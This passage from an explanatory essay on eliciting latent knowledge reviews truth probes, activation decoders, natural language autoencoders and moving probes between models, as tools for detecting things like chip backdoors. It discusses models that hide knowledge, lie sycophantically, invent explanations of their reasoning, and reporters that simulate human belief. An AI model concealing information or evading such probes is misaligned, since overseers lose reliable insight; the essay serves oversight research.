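The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read one property from activations, to tell true statements from false ones. In the hardest test, a probe learned only from the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt. It then had to judge the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt, where the model's own answers were systematically wrong. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Mallen and colleagues compared each probe with a floor, trained to predict Bob's answers, and a ceiling, trained on correct answers with Alice in the prompt:

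share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

On average, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of the gap, for a score of just under 0.8. When the questions didn't also get harder, it recovered 89%. The share recovered ranged from 40% on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 92%, excluding two question sets whose floor and ceiling were too close for a useful comparison.

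Probes on middle layers generalized better than probes on later layers, which fits the idea of a regularizer that penalizes reporters for relying on results computed late. Consistency, another regularizer, did less well on its own. One method looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, and uses correct answers only to decide which end of the probe's scale means "true". It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions together.

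The researchers also tried to detect when a model's answers were untrustworthy, without recovering the correct ones. They recorded the model's activations on Alice's easy questions as a baseline and measured how far new activations departed from it. This method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95.

These results are encouraging, but the experiment didn't include the hardest part of ELK. The researchers knew the correct answers to all the questions, and the models had learned much of the relevant knowledge before light retraining taught them Bob's mistakes. Alice is always right, so a probe whose output matches what Alice would say gets the same score as one whose output matches the truth. In the vault, the corresponding probe would predict what a well-informed person would say and fail when that person was fooled.

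Training can also make a model's knowledge harder to find, as *Did you lie* showed with lie detectors, so it is risky to assume that a probe that worked on Bob will work on any model that conceals information. Friedl and colleagues hope to see experiments on whether honesty carries over from easy questions to hard ones.

### How likely is a human simulator?

Christiano and colleagues describe two common reasons for optimism. Some people expect ELK to be easy in practice, either because reporters trained on easy questions will keep answering honestly or because tools for examining networks will improve. Others think developers can avoid the problem for a while by using only AI systems whose work humans can check with methods such as debate, and then asking those systems to help find a better solution.

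Results from the quirky models lend some support to the first group's view. A linear probe is about the simplest translator possible, since it multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results. If such a probe can find the truth while the model gives wrong answers, translation must be simple for at least some questions. Christiano also considers honest reporting easier to generalize than good decision-making, because "translate your model of the world into mine" describes the same task every time.

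A pessimist can reply that these questions were about arithmetic, science and other subjects that people already understand, so it isn't surprising that the models represented the answers in a convenient form. Christiano and colleagues worry most about networks whose concepts don't correspond neatly to ours at any level. They think language models may already do some of their thinking with such concepts, and that networks may become harder to understand as they become more capable than people.

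Even so, they were fairly hopeful. They had expected that the main difficulty would be finding any penalty that favored the direct translator, but several of their ideas seemed to work against the simplest human simulator. They were no longer sure that the problem had a fundamental obstacle. In 2021, Christiano gave about a 50% chance that some solution works in every case.

Many machine learning researchers hope that a system which becomes honest early in training will stay honest. While a predictor is simple, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer questions about it. Each later improvement to the predictor should then require only a small update to the translator, whereas switching to simulating a person would require a large one. Some entrants in ARC's contest turned this idea into a method that trains a series of reporters for increasingly capable predictors and penalizes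 the difference between each reporter and the next.

The Alignment Research Center answered that a predictor may learn a completely new method of prediction. In the Game of Life, for instance, it might begin by computing each cell and later learn to track gliders. The new method can have little influence on the predictions at first and gain more during training, so the predictor changes smoothly. But the reporter needs a complete new translation as soon as the new method appears. If simulating a person takes fewer parameters than that translation, training will add a human simulator for the new method and keep the direct translator for the old one. The resulting reporter would be honest about whatever the predictor computed with the old method, and people checking its answers might not notice when it switched to simulating a person.

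## Does one trained answerer cover every kind of question?

Since 2024, researchers have built decoders that do much the same job as a reporter. Nobody can train a decoder on every question an overseer might ask, so its value depends on how well it answers questions unlike those it was trained on.

A probe avoids this problem by answering only one question. For a linear probe, the answer is a probability:

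p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The question doesn't appear in the formula. An engineer with a probe for overheating needs new labeled examples and new weights before she can ask about a backdoor. A decoder takes the question as an input, so she can ask it about the backdoor immediately. It will reply whether or not it has learned to find the answer.

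### How researchers build a decoder

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about activations and a way to train a decoder for it. Their method works roughly like this:

1. Give the target model an instruction and an ordinary message, such as "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?"
2. Record the activations at a middle layer, often for the message alone. Language models carry information forward from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations for the message still contain traces of the instruction.
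3. Make a copy of the target model to serve as the decoder. Insert the recorded activations into its input, followed by a question such as "How will the assistant speak?"
4. Adjust the decoder's parameters to make the correct answer, "Like a pirate", more probable.

The second step leaves out the instruction's own activations, which stops the decoder from simply reading the word "pirate" from them. Another language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, wrote the 16,732 training examples. The instruction set a goal in 4,670 of them, described a persona in 3,359, and supplied information for later questions in 8,703.

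Pan and colleagues then asked the decoder about relations absent from its training questions, such as which currency a country uses. The decoder averaged 70% accuracy over six relations, while linear probes averaged 38%, even though they were trained on data for these specific tasks. The decoder's accuracy ranged from 90% for an athlete's sport to 39% for a star's constellation. For athletes' playing positions, a probe scored 76% and the decoder 65%.

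In another test, the target model role-played a famous person, and the decoder had to identify that person from the activations for the user's messages. None of the people had appeared in the decoder's training. GPT-4 did the same task with the whole conversation, including the target's replies. The decoder beat GPT-4 by 18.7 percentage points when all 25 candidates were scientists, and by 2.7 points when they were a more varied group. In one conversation, the target wrote a sentence about a codebreaker that could have come from Claude Shannon or Alan Turing. The decoder gave information theory, which is Shannon's, as the speaker's most famous discovery.

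The design isn't limited to language models: *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) applies it to a network that generates images.

### Questions further from the training data

*Activation Oracles* tests whether more varied training helps a decoder with unfamiliar questions. Its decoders trained on about a million examples. About 64,000 were questions about system prompts from Pan and colleagues' data, and 336,000 were yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. In the other 600,000, the decoder had to predict the text just before or after the tokens whose activations it received. These examples are easy to produce because the correct answer is already in the text.

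The researchers held out seven other sets of yes-or-no questions, including which language a sentence is in and whether a headline is about China. Trained decoders did better on these than untrained ones, which scored near chance. But the answers to such questions are visible in the text the target has just processed.

A harder test used target models with secrets that their prompts never mention. When the secret was a word that the model only hints at, the decoder named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. It identified a hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. When a model had learned to assume the user's gender and deny doing so, the decoder named the assumed gender correctly about 97% of the time, compared with about half for guessing.

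The decoders did much worse on biographical facts. The researchers taught target models the favorite foods, sports and other details of 100 invented people. The target models correctly answered more than 80% of direct questions about these details. The decoders, which received activations from a prompt containing only a person's name, recovered about 14% of the answers from three open-weight models (ones anyone can download) and 35% from Claude Haiku 3.5. The target models may account for part of the gap. They scored only about 55% on yes-or-no versions of the same questions, so their knowledge may be too fragile to show up clearly in the activations for a name.

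More varied training did help. In ten of twelve comparisons, decoders did best with all three kinds of training data. Replacing some of the questions with text prediction also improved most scores, even with the same total number of examples.

However, the results depend on choices that an overseer would find hard to make. The decoder found the secret word more often when it received activations from one well-chosen token than from the whole sequence, but the whole sequence worked better in most other tests. An engineer looking for an unknown backdoor couldn't compare these options as the researchers did, because the researchers already knew the secrets.

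Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, try to make a decoder's answers easier to check. They put an *encoder* between the target and the decoder. The encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 learned concepts and passes on only the 16 that are most active at each token:

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b).

Here a is the list of activations, and W_enc measures how strongly each concept is present. TopK keeps the k strongest concepts (k is 16) and sets the rest to zero, and W_emb turns the result back into a list that the decoder can take as input. The encoder does not receive the question, so the concepts it selects must be useful for many questions. It learns to select them by training on ordinary web text, where the decoder predicts the next 16 tokens from the concepts it receives.

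Huang and colleagues then trained the decoder on questions about 78 attributes of users, such as employment, and tested it on two others, age and gender. With enough web text, the decoder did about as well as one that read the full activations. The narrow channel hurt performance more on some other questions. In one test, the target model was about to give dangerous instructions in response to a complicated jailbreak prompt. Removing the channel more than tripled the rate at which the decoder recognized the danger. An encoder that doesn't receive the question may discard the concept that the answer depends on.

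The advantage is that people can inspect the concepts behind an answer. When the target refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but about half the time the decoder said the target was concerned about legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts included "legal or formal contexts". That description also mentions full stops, so the concept may be active in plenty of harmless text, which makes it weak support for a claim about the target's motives.

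Varied training doesn't make a decoder the best tool for every question. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) gave decoders extra training on a set of narrow tasks, but the decoders consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. An engineer who knows which question matters and has labeled examples may as well train a probe. She needs a decoder for the questions she didn't foresee, but for those she has no probe to compare it with.

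### Could a single truth probe be enough?

A probe could cover every topic if it classified statements as true or false. The engineer could turn her question into the statement "This processor contains a backdoor" and have the probe classify it. This would work only if the network represented truth in the same way for every kind of statement, a property Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity.

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that language models have *truth directions*, sets of probe weights that separate true statements from false ones and also work on new datasets. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecks this claim by comparing the probes with a classifier that uses only the wording of each statement. Both were trained on comparisons between numbers and tested on statements about Spanish–English translation. The classifier scored 0.49, about the same as guessing, but probes on models with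 13 billion and 70 billion parameters both scored 0.97, so wording can't explain their success.

A much smaller change caused more trouble. The classifier trained on statements that one number is larger than another scored 0.00 on statements that one number is smaller. A rule such as "true if the first number is big" would produce this score, because it gets every "smaller" statement backwards. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model made nearly the same mistake, scoring 0.07. The probe on the larger model scored 0.55, only slightly better than guessing.

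*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar reversal for negation. Probes trained on simple factual statements without "not" separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, they ranked nearly every false negated statement above every true one. This may be because these layers register whether two ideas go together. Paris and France go together in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so a probe that detects the match will classify both statements as true. The probes handled negation well in the middle layers, but an engineer who tested only on statements without "not" would have had no reason to prefer those layers.

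How well a probe works also depends on why a model says something false. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes carried over well between most of them but failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and on "expectation-inverted" lying. A probe trained on all the categories together did well on all of them. The paper concludes that networks contain some truth directions that apply broadly and others that apply only to particular subjects.

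This is good evidence that one set of weights can serve many purposes. But the combined probe was trained on examples of every category it was tested on, so we can't infer from its success how it would handle a new kind of lie. The paper also finds that training a language model to be a chat assistant moves sycophantic lying further from other kinds of truth, so a probe that works before this training may fail afterwards.

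### Is the decoder reading or guessing?

A decoder is a language model with a lot of general knowledge. If the target has just processed "players such as LeBron James" and we ask the decoder which sport they play, it may answer correctly from its own knowledge, in which case the answer isn't evidence about the target.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving a language model the question and the text the target had read, but not the target's activations. On the six relations from Pan and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.64 this way, the same as a trained decoder that read the activations. Another model, Ministral, scored 0.68 without the activations and 0.61 with them.

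A decoder that receives only activations can still rely on the text if it can reconstruct the text from them, which researchers call *text inversion*. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a separate model to turn activations back into text, then answered the questions from its reconstructions. For most of the relations, this method matched the decoder that read the activations directly.

To rule out both kinds of shortcut, they used facts that only the target had learned. In one version, they shuffled the details of invented people, so that a person's name no longer suggested the right country or food. The decoder's answers fitted the original details better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it was mostly guessing from the names. In another version, the people and all their attributes were pure fantasy, and the decoder got nothing right.

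They also reversed the test, teaching the fantasy facts to the decoder but not to the target. A decoder that only read activations would have no information about these people, but this one often gave the answers it had learned. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing explains some of its score, but probably not the 0.45 it reached on favorite foods.

| Control | What we expect from a decoder that guesses | Result |
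|---|---|---|
| Replace the activations with the input text | The score stays about the same | 0.64 with activations, 0.64 with text |
| Teach invented facts only to the target | It gets almost nothing right | 0.00 on all six attributes |
| Teach invented facts only to the decoder | It gives those facts anyway | 0.12 to 0.45, depending on the attribute |
| Add a concept to the activations for the message "Hi." | It doesn't name the concept | It often names the concept |

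The last row, from Huang and colleagues, favors the decoder. They added a list of numbers representing a concept, such as oceans, to the target's activations. The message "Hi." gave no clue to the concept, but their decoder named the concept much more often than the target did. The secret-word results in *Activation Oracles* are also hard to explain by guessing, since the word never appeared in the text. Decoders can therefore read some information from activations, but a correct answer doesn't show that the decoder did so in that case.

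Another of Huang and colleagues' tests is less convincing for this reason. They asked a model for a large prime number and gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to make up a clever method. The decoders usually revealed the hint, which is a more honest answer. But the hint was in the user's message, and the decoders received the activations for that message, so text inversion would have been enough to reveal it.

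Newer designs are meant to make guessing harder. *PRISM* (2026) sets the task of recovering a model's instructions from the activations it produces while writing its reply, without the activations from the prompt. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) has the decoder describe an activation without being given the question. Bauer and colleagues instead changed the training questions. They split a model's written reasoning in two and had another language model write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first but might be answerable from the activations. This raised the decoder's score on their set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and all their changes together raised it to 0.435.

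### Training without an answer key

These improvements still require correct answers to train on, and nobody has correct answers to the questions that matter most to an overseer. Pan and colleagues took their answers from the instructions they had given the target. *Activation Oracles* adds labeled datasets and surrounding text. Huang and colleagues used conversations in which the target's answers to several questions all fitted the same assumption about the user, so the labels reflect beliefs that the target's answers revealed. None of these sources includes a case where the network has information that people don't, so they can't separate honest decoders from human simulators, which report what a person would believe.

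Bauer and colleagues think the labels in Pan and colleagues' data also teach a decoder to guess or be vague, because the activations often don't contain the answers. Pan and colleagues had warned that their training might encourage made-up answers. The decoders in *Activation Oracles* never learned to express uncertainty and often answer even when they have little information.

A decoder may find the right information and still give a useless reply. Bauer and colleagues asked decoders whether a model was being sycophantic. The decoders tended to say "No" whether or not it was, so only 50% of their answers were correct. But 83% of the time, they gave "Yes" a higher probability in a random sycophantic case than in a random honest one. An engineer who asked about a backdoor and read only the word "No" would miss this kind of signal. To use it, she would need to work out from known cases how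 high the probability of "Yes" should be before she worries.

Bauer and colleagues recommend asking the same question repeatedly. On a secret-word task, single answers were correct 46.6% of the time. When they sampled ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Out of 1,000 secrets, the engineer would get about 183 right answers, 11 wrong ones and no answer for the other 806. This is useful if she wants a few reliable leads, but it is far from complete. Checking for agreement also can't reveal an error that the decoder makes every time.

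Researchers can plant a secret in a model so that they know the right answer, but planted secrets are usually simpler than what ordinary training would produce. In one such test, *Activation Oracles* used models retrained to give bad advice about subjects such as finance and medicine. An AI investigator that read the decoder's descriptions scored an average of 2 out of 5, where 2 means roughly identifying the subject of the retraining without noticing that the advice was bad. Most of these models behaved normally on other subjects, so there may have been little more to find.

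Anthropic's natural language autoencoders do without labeled answers altogether, because training rewards only how accurately a second model reconstructs the activation from the description. The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is an activation, ĥ its reconstruction and h̄ the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always giving the average scores 0. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports scores of about 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models, and stresses that they don't measure truth.

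This is a serious limitation because the two models train together. If the first always wrote "the user is a sailor" for a certain pattern, and the second learned to turn that phrase back into the same pattern, the false description would work as a code and earn a high score. Starting both models as copies of the target probably discourages arbitrary codes, since the words already have meanings for them. But *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the autoencoders' false claims about what the target has read don't become less frequent with further training. If accurate reconstruction depended on true descriptions, we would expect the false claims to become rarer.

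### Information that may not fit into words

Even a perfectly honest decoder could fail if the network's information has no good description in English. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) investigates the related question of how much of its internal information Claude itself can put into words.

The researchers measure how a small change to an activation would affect what the model says, now or later in the text. They average this effect over a thousand prompts to get a table of numbers for each layer ℓ:

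J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ],

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at token t and h_final,t′ is the final layer's activation at the same token or a later one. Applying this table to an activation gives a score for each word in the model's vocabulary. A high score means that the activation tends to make the model more likely to say that word at some point. The researchers call the method the *Jacobian lens*.

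In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to copy a sentence about an old painting while working out 3² − 2 without writing out the calculation. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". Neither number appeared in the model's output, so information can be easy to put into words even when the model doesn't output it.

However, most of a concept's representation lies outside the part that the lens picks out. The researchers recorded the activations that represent various concepts and split each into a verbalizable part, made up of at most 16 of the lens's word patterns, and a remainder. The verbalizable part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped one part of that item's representation for another item's just before the model answered. Swapping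 the verbalizable part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for a change of the same size to the remainder. The remainder's effect disappeared when they stopped it from influencing the verbalizable part at later layers.

The 93% figure is a share of variance, so it doesn't show that 93% of what the model knows can't be expressed. Variance measures the size of a pattern, and a large pattern may contain little information or repeat what is already in the small one. The lens is also built to find concepts that match a single token, so it misses some that take several words. Finally, the experiments test what the model itself can report, but a decoder receives the whole activation and might learn to read parts that the model can't use in its own answers.

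Another experiment shows more directly that a model can use information without having it ready to put into words. Researchers gave the model a passage in which the next word should be an adjective. When they had first asked it to predict the next word, it produced an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared among the lens's top words. When they had first asked for the part of speech, "adjective" appeared while the model was still reading the passage. The model used the grammatical information both times, but the label was ready only when the question required it.

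A person can name that property because grammar already has a word for it. But a network might use patterns that no human language has a word for, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their training can't correct a mismatch between the model's concepts and ours. Describing such a pattern could take a long explanation, whereas the decoder's training data contain short answers, and nobody would know how to write the correct explanation to train it on.

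The grammar experiment also suggests a practical difficulty for the chip engineer. She would normally record the network's activations while it designs a processor and question the decoder afterwards, when her question can no longer affect what the network made easy to put into words. Asking the network about backdoors before it starts might make the relevant information readable, but it would also tell a dishonest network what she is looking for.

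## Does one answerer work for different models?

Suppose the engineer has a decoder that answers her questions about the chip-designing network, and the developer then releases a new network. She wants to reuse as much of her work as she can. She might keep the *answerer*, meaning the decoder with all its trained parameters. She might have to discard the decoder but keep the *recipe*, the steps she used to train it, and repeat them on the new network. Or she might keep only the *standard* by which she judges answers, such as whether they leave out any information the network contains.

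Universality in Christiano's practical sense requires only that the recipe and the standard carry over from one model to another. Most decoders so far provide only a recipe. *Activation Oracles*, for example, trained each model to explain its own activations.

A recipe can also work better on some models than on others, even if it runs on all of them. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) compares several kinds of decoder on the same questions and scores how close each answer is in meaning to the correct one, with 1 for an exact match. On questions about facts in a short text, the recipe from *Activation Oracles* scored 0.397 for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.158 for Qwen3-4B, a smaller model. Pan and colleagues' recipe scored 0.408 for the Llama model and 0.349 for the Qwen model. An engineer who has tested a recipe on one model therefore has to test it again before using it on another.

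### Why different networks might be alike

Using one answerer for different networks would be easier if those networks represented the world in similar ways. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed an early version of this idea in *Zoom In*, claiming that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". *Features* are the properties that parts of a network respond to, and *circuits* are groups of features that the network's weights connect. Their evidence was a few simple features, such as curve detectors, that had formed in image networks with different designs, and they said more work was needed to learn whether these were typical. Detecting curves is useful to almost any network that processes images well, but it is less clear that every network that designs processors would represent a backdoor in the same way.

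In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the broader claim that networks with different training data and goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Like the shadows, images and texts are partial records of the same world. They argue that the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them, and that larger networks are more likely to find the best one.

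To measure similarity, they ignore individual activations and compare which inputs each network treats as alike. If f(x) is the list of numbers that a network computes for input x, the similarity of two inputs is

K(x_i, x_j) = f(x_i) · f(x_j).

For each input, they find its k nearest neighbors according to each network and count how many the two networks have in common. With n inputs, the score is

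alignment = (1/n) Σ_i |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two sets of neighbors. If two networks each pick the ten processors most similar to a given one, and three appear in both lists, that processor contributes 0.3.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Better language models were also more similar to image networks when the language models read captions and the image networks saw the matching pictures. But the highest score between a language model and an image network was only 0.16, meaning they shared about 16% of each input's nearest neighbors. With 1,000 inputs and ten neighbors, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01, so 0.16 is well above chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

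Even a perfect score wouldn't let the engineer reuse her decoder unchanged. If we rotate every list of activations in the same way, the numbers change but the similarities stay the same, because (Ra) · (Rb) = a · b for any rotation R. Two networks can therefore have identical similarities between inputs while a probe for one is useless on the other. The engineer would first need to find the rotation, or a more complicated map, that turns one network's activations into the other's. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) claims that a rotation is approximately enough for language and image models. It fits the rotation on some concepts and tests it on others.

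### Translation without a dictionary

An *embedding model* turns a whole text into one list of numbers, its embedding, which search software can use to find texts with similar meanings. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between embedding models without any text that both models had encoded. For each pair of models, they used a million passages encoded by one and a different million encoded by the other. Their method, vec2vec, trains a translator to produce embeddings that a second network can't distinguish from the target model's own. It also requires that translating an embedding there and back returns the original, and that translation preserves the similarities between passages. When they dropped either of these two requirements for one pair of models, translation failed almost completely.

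To test a translation, they checked whether it was closer to the correct embedding than to any other in a large set. They also measured *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. These are the results for translating from a model named Granite to one named GTE:

| Method | Texts | Average cosine similarity | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | Passages like those in training | 0.87 | 95% |
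| vec2vec | Tweets | 0.85 | 95% |
| vec2vec | Medical records | 0.85 | 8% |
| Simpler matching method | Passages like those in training | 0.85 | 0% |

The first row is good evidence that the two models organize ordinary text in similar ways. The last two rows show that we can infer little from cosine similarity, since a method that matched nothing scored almost as well. On medical records, 36% of the translated embeddings had a correct disease description among their ten closest, compared with 100% when GTE encoded the records directly.

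Medical records may be hard to match partly because they resemble one another. But the engineer has the same difficulty if she needs to tell a processor with a backdoor from a nearly identical one without it. Vec2vec did much better between some models, and it matched every medical record correctly between GTE and Stella, which were built on the same earlier network.

Matching also improved with more training data. For another pair of models, Jha and colleagues matched 1% of passages when they trained on 10,000 embeddings from the first model, 81% with 50,000 and 92% with a million. These results support the idea that networks are alike, but they bear only indirectly on whether an answerer can be reused, because embeddings are a model's final output and the study didn't test answering questions about internal states.

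### Moving a probe

Probes give a more direct test. Suppose w_A is a probe for network A and we want to use it on network B. We first fit a map that turns B's activations h_B into approximations of A's, and then apply the probe:

w_A · (M h_B + b) = (Mᵀ w_A) · h_B + constant.

The right side shows that Mᵀ w_A works as a probe for B. This probe needs no labeled examples from B, because the map is fitted only on texts run through both networks.

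In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred probes between smaller and larger models from the same family, trained on the same data. On average over eight datasets, a probe trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model was about as accurate on the 160-million-parameter version as a probe trained on that version. They also moved a learned dictionary of concepts between these two models. It needed further training, but starting from it saved 30–50% of the computation needed to reach a high level of accuracy.

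Models from different families are a harder test. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and Google's Gemma-3-12B. They fitted each map on 12,800 Wikipedia texts, then moved probes for truthfulness and for positive or negative sentiment from one model to another. They used the ranking score from Mallen and colleagues' experiment, where guessing gives 0.5. The moved probes beat guessing by 81–91% as much as the target model's own probes did.

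This sounds like a small loss, but it could matter a great deal to an overseer. Suppose the target's own probe scores 0.97 and the moved probe keeps 85% of its advantage. The moved probe then scores

0.5 + 0.85 × (0.97 − 0.5) ≈ 0.90.

If each probe's outputs are normally distributed, with the same spread for clean and backdoored processors, then catching 90% of backdoors would mean false alarms on about 8% of clean processors with the original probe and about 30% with the moved one.

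Sadeghi and Becker also tested *steering*, in which researchers add a list of numbers to a model's activations to change what it does. Steering directions moved between models kept 44–93% of their effect, and did worse than the corresponding probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by thresholds they had fixed in advance, so this is only a tendency in three models. Chen and colleagues found that steering a model to reply in another language carried over well for some languages and poorly for others. If information must affect what a network does to count as knowledge, probes alone may make two networks look more alike than they are.

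In another of Sadeghi and Becker's tests, the standard stayed the same across models but the correct answers changed. They asked each model 4,000 factual questions and trained probes to predict whether it would answer correctly in any of six attempts. The probes carried over well between models, keeping 89–96% of their advantage. But the models agreed only moderately about which questions they couldn't answer, with scores of 0.56–0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The engineer therefore has to work out the correct answers separately for each model.

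### Moving a decoder

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* tests whether one decoder can answer questions about several models. The decoder is based on Qwen3-4B, and an *adapter* converts another model's activations into a form the decoder can use. Training has two stages. The first trains the adapter on 469,000 examples to help the decoder reconstruct the other model's input text. The second trains the adapter and some parameters added to the decoder on 950,000 questions and answers.

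The researchers compared three arrangements for reading activations from Llama-3.1-8B:

| Decoder | What they trained for Llama | Score on all questions | Score on facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama itself | Adapter and decoder | 0.379 | 0.421 |
| Qwen | Adapter and decoder | 0.369 | 0.402 |
| Qwen, already trained to read its own activations | Adapter only | 0.346 | 0.381 |

Only the last row tests whether a trained answerer carries over to another model. The loss is modest, and there was none in the other direction, when a decoder trained on Llama's activations read Qwen's. But the adapter has about 241 million parameters and the added part of the decoder has 132 million, so training only the adapter still replaces roughly two thirds of what the original training adjusted. The adapter training also has to be repeated for every layer the engineer wants to read.

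The questions were also easy in that they concerned passages of at most 64 tokens that the other model had just read. The adapter does supply information, because a trained decoder without it did much worse on facts. But the decoder may be relying on text inversion, which the first stage teaches. Text inversion could work for any model that keeps a good record of its input, whatever the model has concluded about that input. The experiment did not test the shared decoder on a secret that only the other model had learned.

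### Rare information and new concepts

The engineer cares most about facts that seldom come up, and a learned map is likely to lose exactly those. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps by *ridge regression*, which looks for the M and b that minimize

Σ ‖h_A − M h_B − b‖² + α‖M‖².

The last term penalizes large numbers in M. Suppose network B has a pattern u that is active only when B detects a backdoor, and none of the texts used for fitting involves one. Translating u can't reduce the error on those texts, so the penalty makes M u = 0. The translated activations are then the same whether or not B has detected a backdoor, so no answerer that reads them can distinguish the two cases, even if the map is nearly perfect on average.

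Real texts are more varied than this, so the loss will usually be partial. Sadeghi and Becker's maps accounted for 48–70% of the variance in activations on neutral text but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Fitting the map on more varied texts should help, and it takes little extra work because the texts don't need labels. But the engineer can't be sure of including the right texts for a danger she hasn't thought of.

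A larger model may also have concepts that a smaller one lacks. If the smaller model's lists contain 2,000 numbers and the larger model's contain 3,500, a linear map can carry the smaller model's features into at most 2,000 of the 3,500 dimensions. Chen and colleagues think this partly explains why dictionaries of concepts work worse when moved to a larger model. Huh and colleagues suggest that when one network has less information or capacity than another, the two can align only up to a limit.

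A decoder needn't be as large as the model it reads. The shared Qwen decoder has 4 billion parameters but scored 0.377 on Yi-1.5-34B, a model more than eight times its size. That was better than its score on any of the smaller models from other families. However, this result concerns the contents of short passages, which both models can presumably understand.

The Platonic hypothesis suggests a different reply, that networks should become more alike as they improve. This may well make it easier to move an answerer between two strong networks. But Huh and colleagues found that weak image networks differed more from one another. The engineer would like to train her answerer on a weak network, where people can check answers most easily, and then move it to a strong one. The hypothesis gives her less reason to expect that to work. It also applies only to networks that perform many tasks. Huh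 and colleagues say a specialized system may use shortcuts or representations detached from reality, and a network that only designs processors could be such a system.

### What are networks converging on?

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but calls the Platonic explanation unmotivated. It objects that Huh and colleagues never explain what it means for a network to "know" the statistics of reality, so we must either credit networks with literal knowledge or treat "know" as a metaphor. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent alignment may come from random or spurious correlations, which become easier to find as the space of possible correlations grows.

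The similarity between the two networks can't all be due to chance, because a probe moved from one to the other by a map that never saw its labels kept more than 80% of its advantage on new examples. But the networks may be alike because they learned from similar data, which reflects what people chose to photograph and write about. Two networks could share a concept of a dog, or a popular misconception, because people talk about it. A network trained mainly on protein structures or circuit layouts might develop concepts that neither of them has.

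A defender can answer that an overseer doesn't need a theory of reality. If current networks are similar enough for her answerer to carry over from one to another, the cause of the similarity doesn't matter today. This is fair as long as developers keep training networks on similar data, but she would have to check again whenever they change the data.

Convergence also wouldn't make networks safe. Two networks can have the same concept of a backdoor while one uses it to remove backdoors and the other uses it to insert them. Shared concepts don't determine a network's aims, though they might make it easier to ask the network about them.

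### Agreement between models doesn't show completeness

Even if an answerer could be moved between any two networks without loss, it would still leave out everything on the new network that it left out on the old one. The percentages for moved probes compare them with the target's own probes, so a result of 100% would mean only that the moved probe was as good as the target's own. Some activation oracles recovered 14% of the biographical facts a model had learned. If they were moved perfectly to another model, they would recover 14% of such facts there too.

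A dishonest answerer might transfer between models more easily than an honest one. Representing what people believe helps networks trained on human writing predict what people will write. These networks may differ more in how they represent facts that no person has noticed. A human simulator needs only the beliefs, so it could work on different networks. Christiano and colleagues considered exploiting this weakness when they discussed tying a reporter to one predictor.

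If the engineer applies the same decoder to two networks and gets "no backdoor" both times, she has learned less than it seems, because both networks may have missed a backdoor in the processor, or both may have detected it in a way the decoder can't read. She learns more if the answers differ, because then either the decoder is wrong about one network or one network has information the other lacks. In both cases, she has a reason to examine the processor again.
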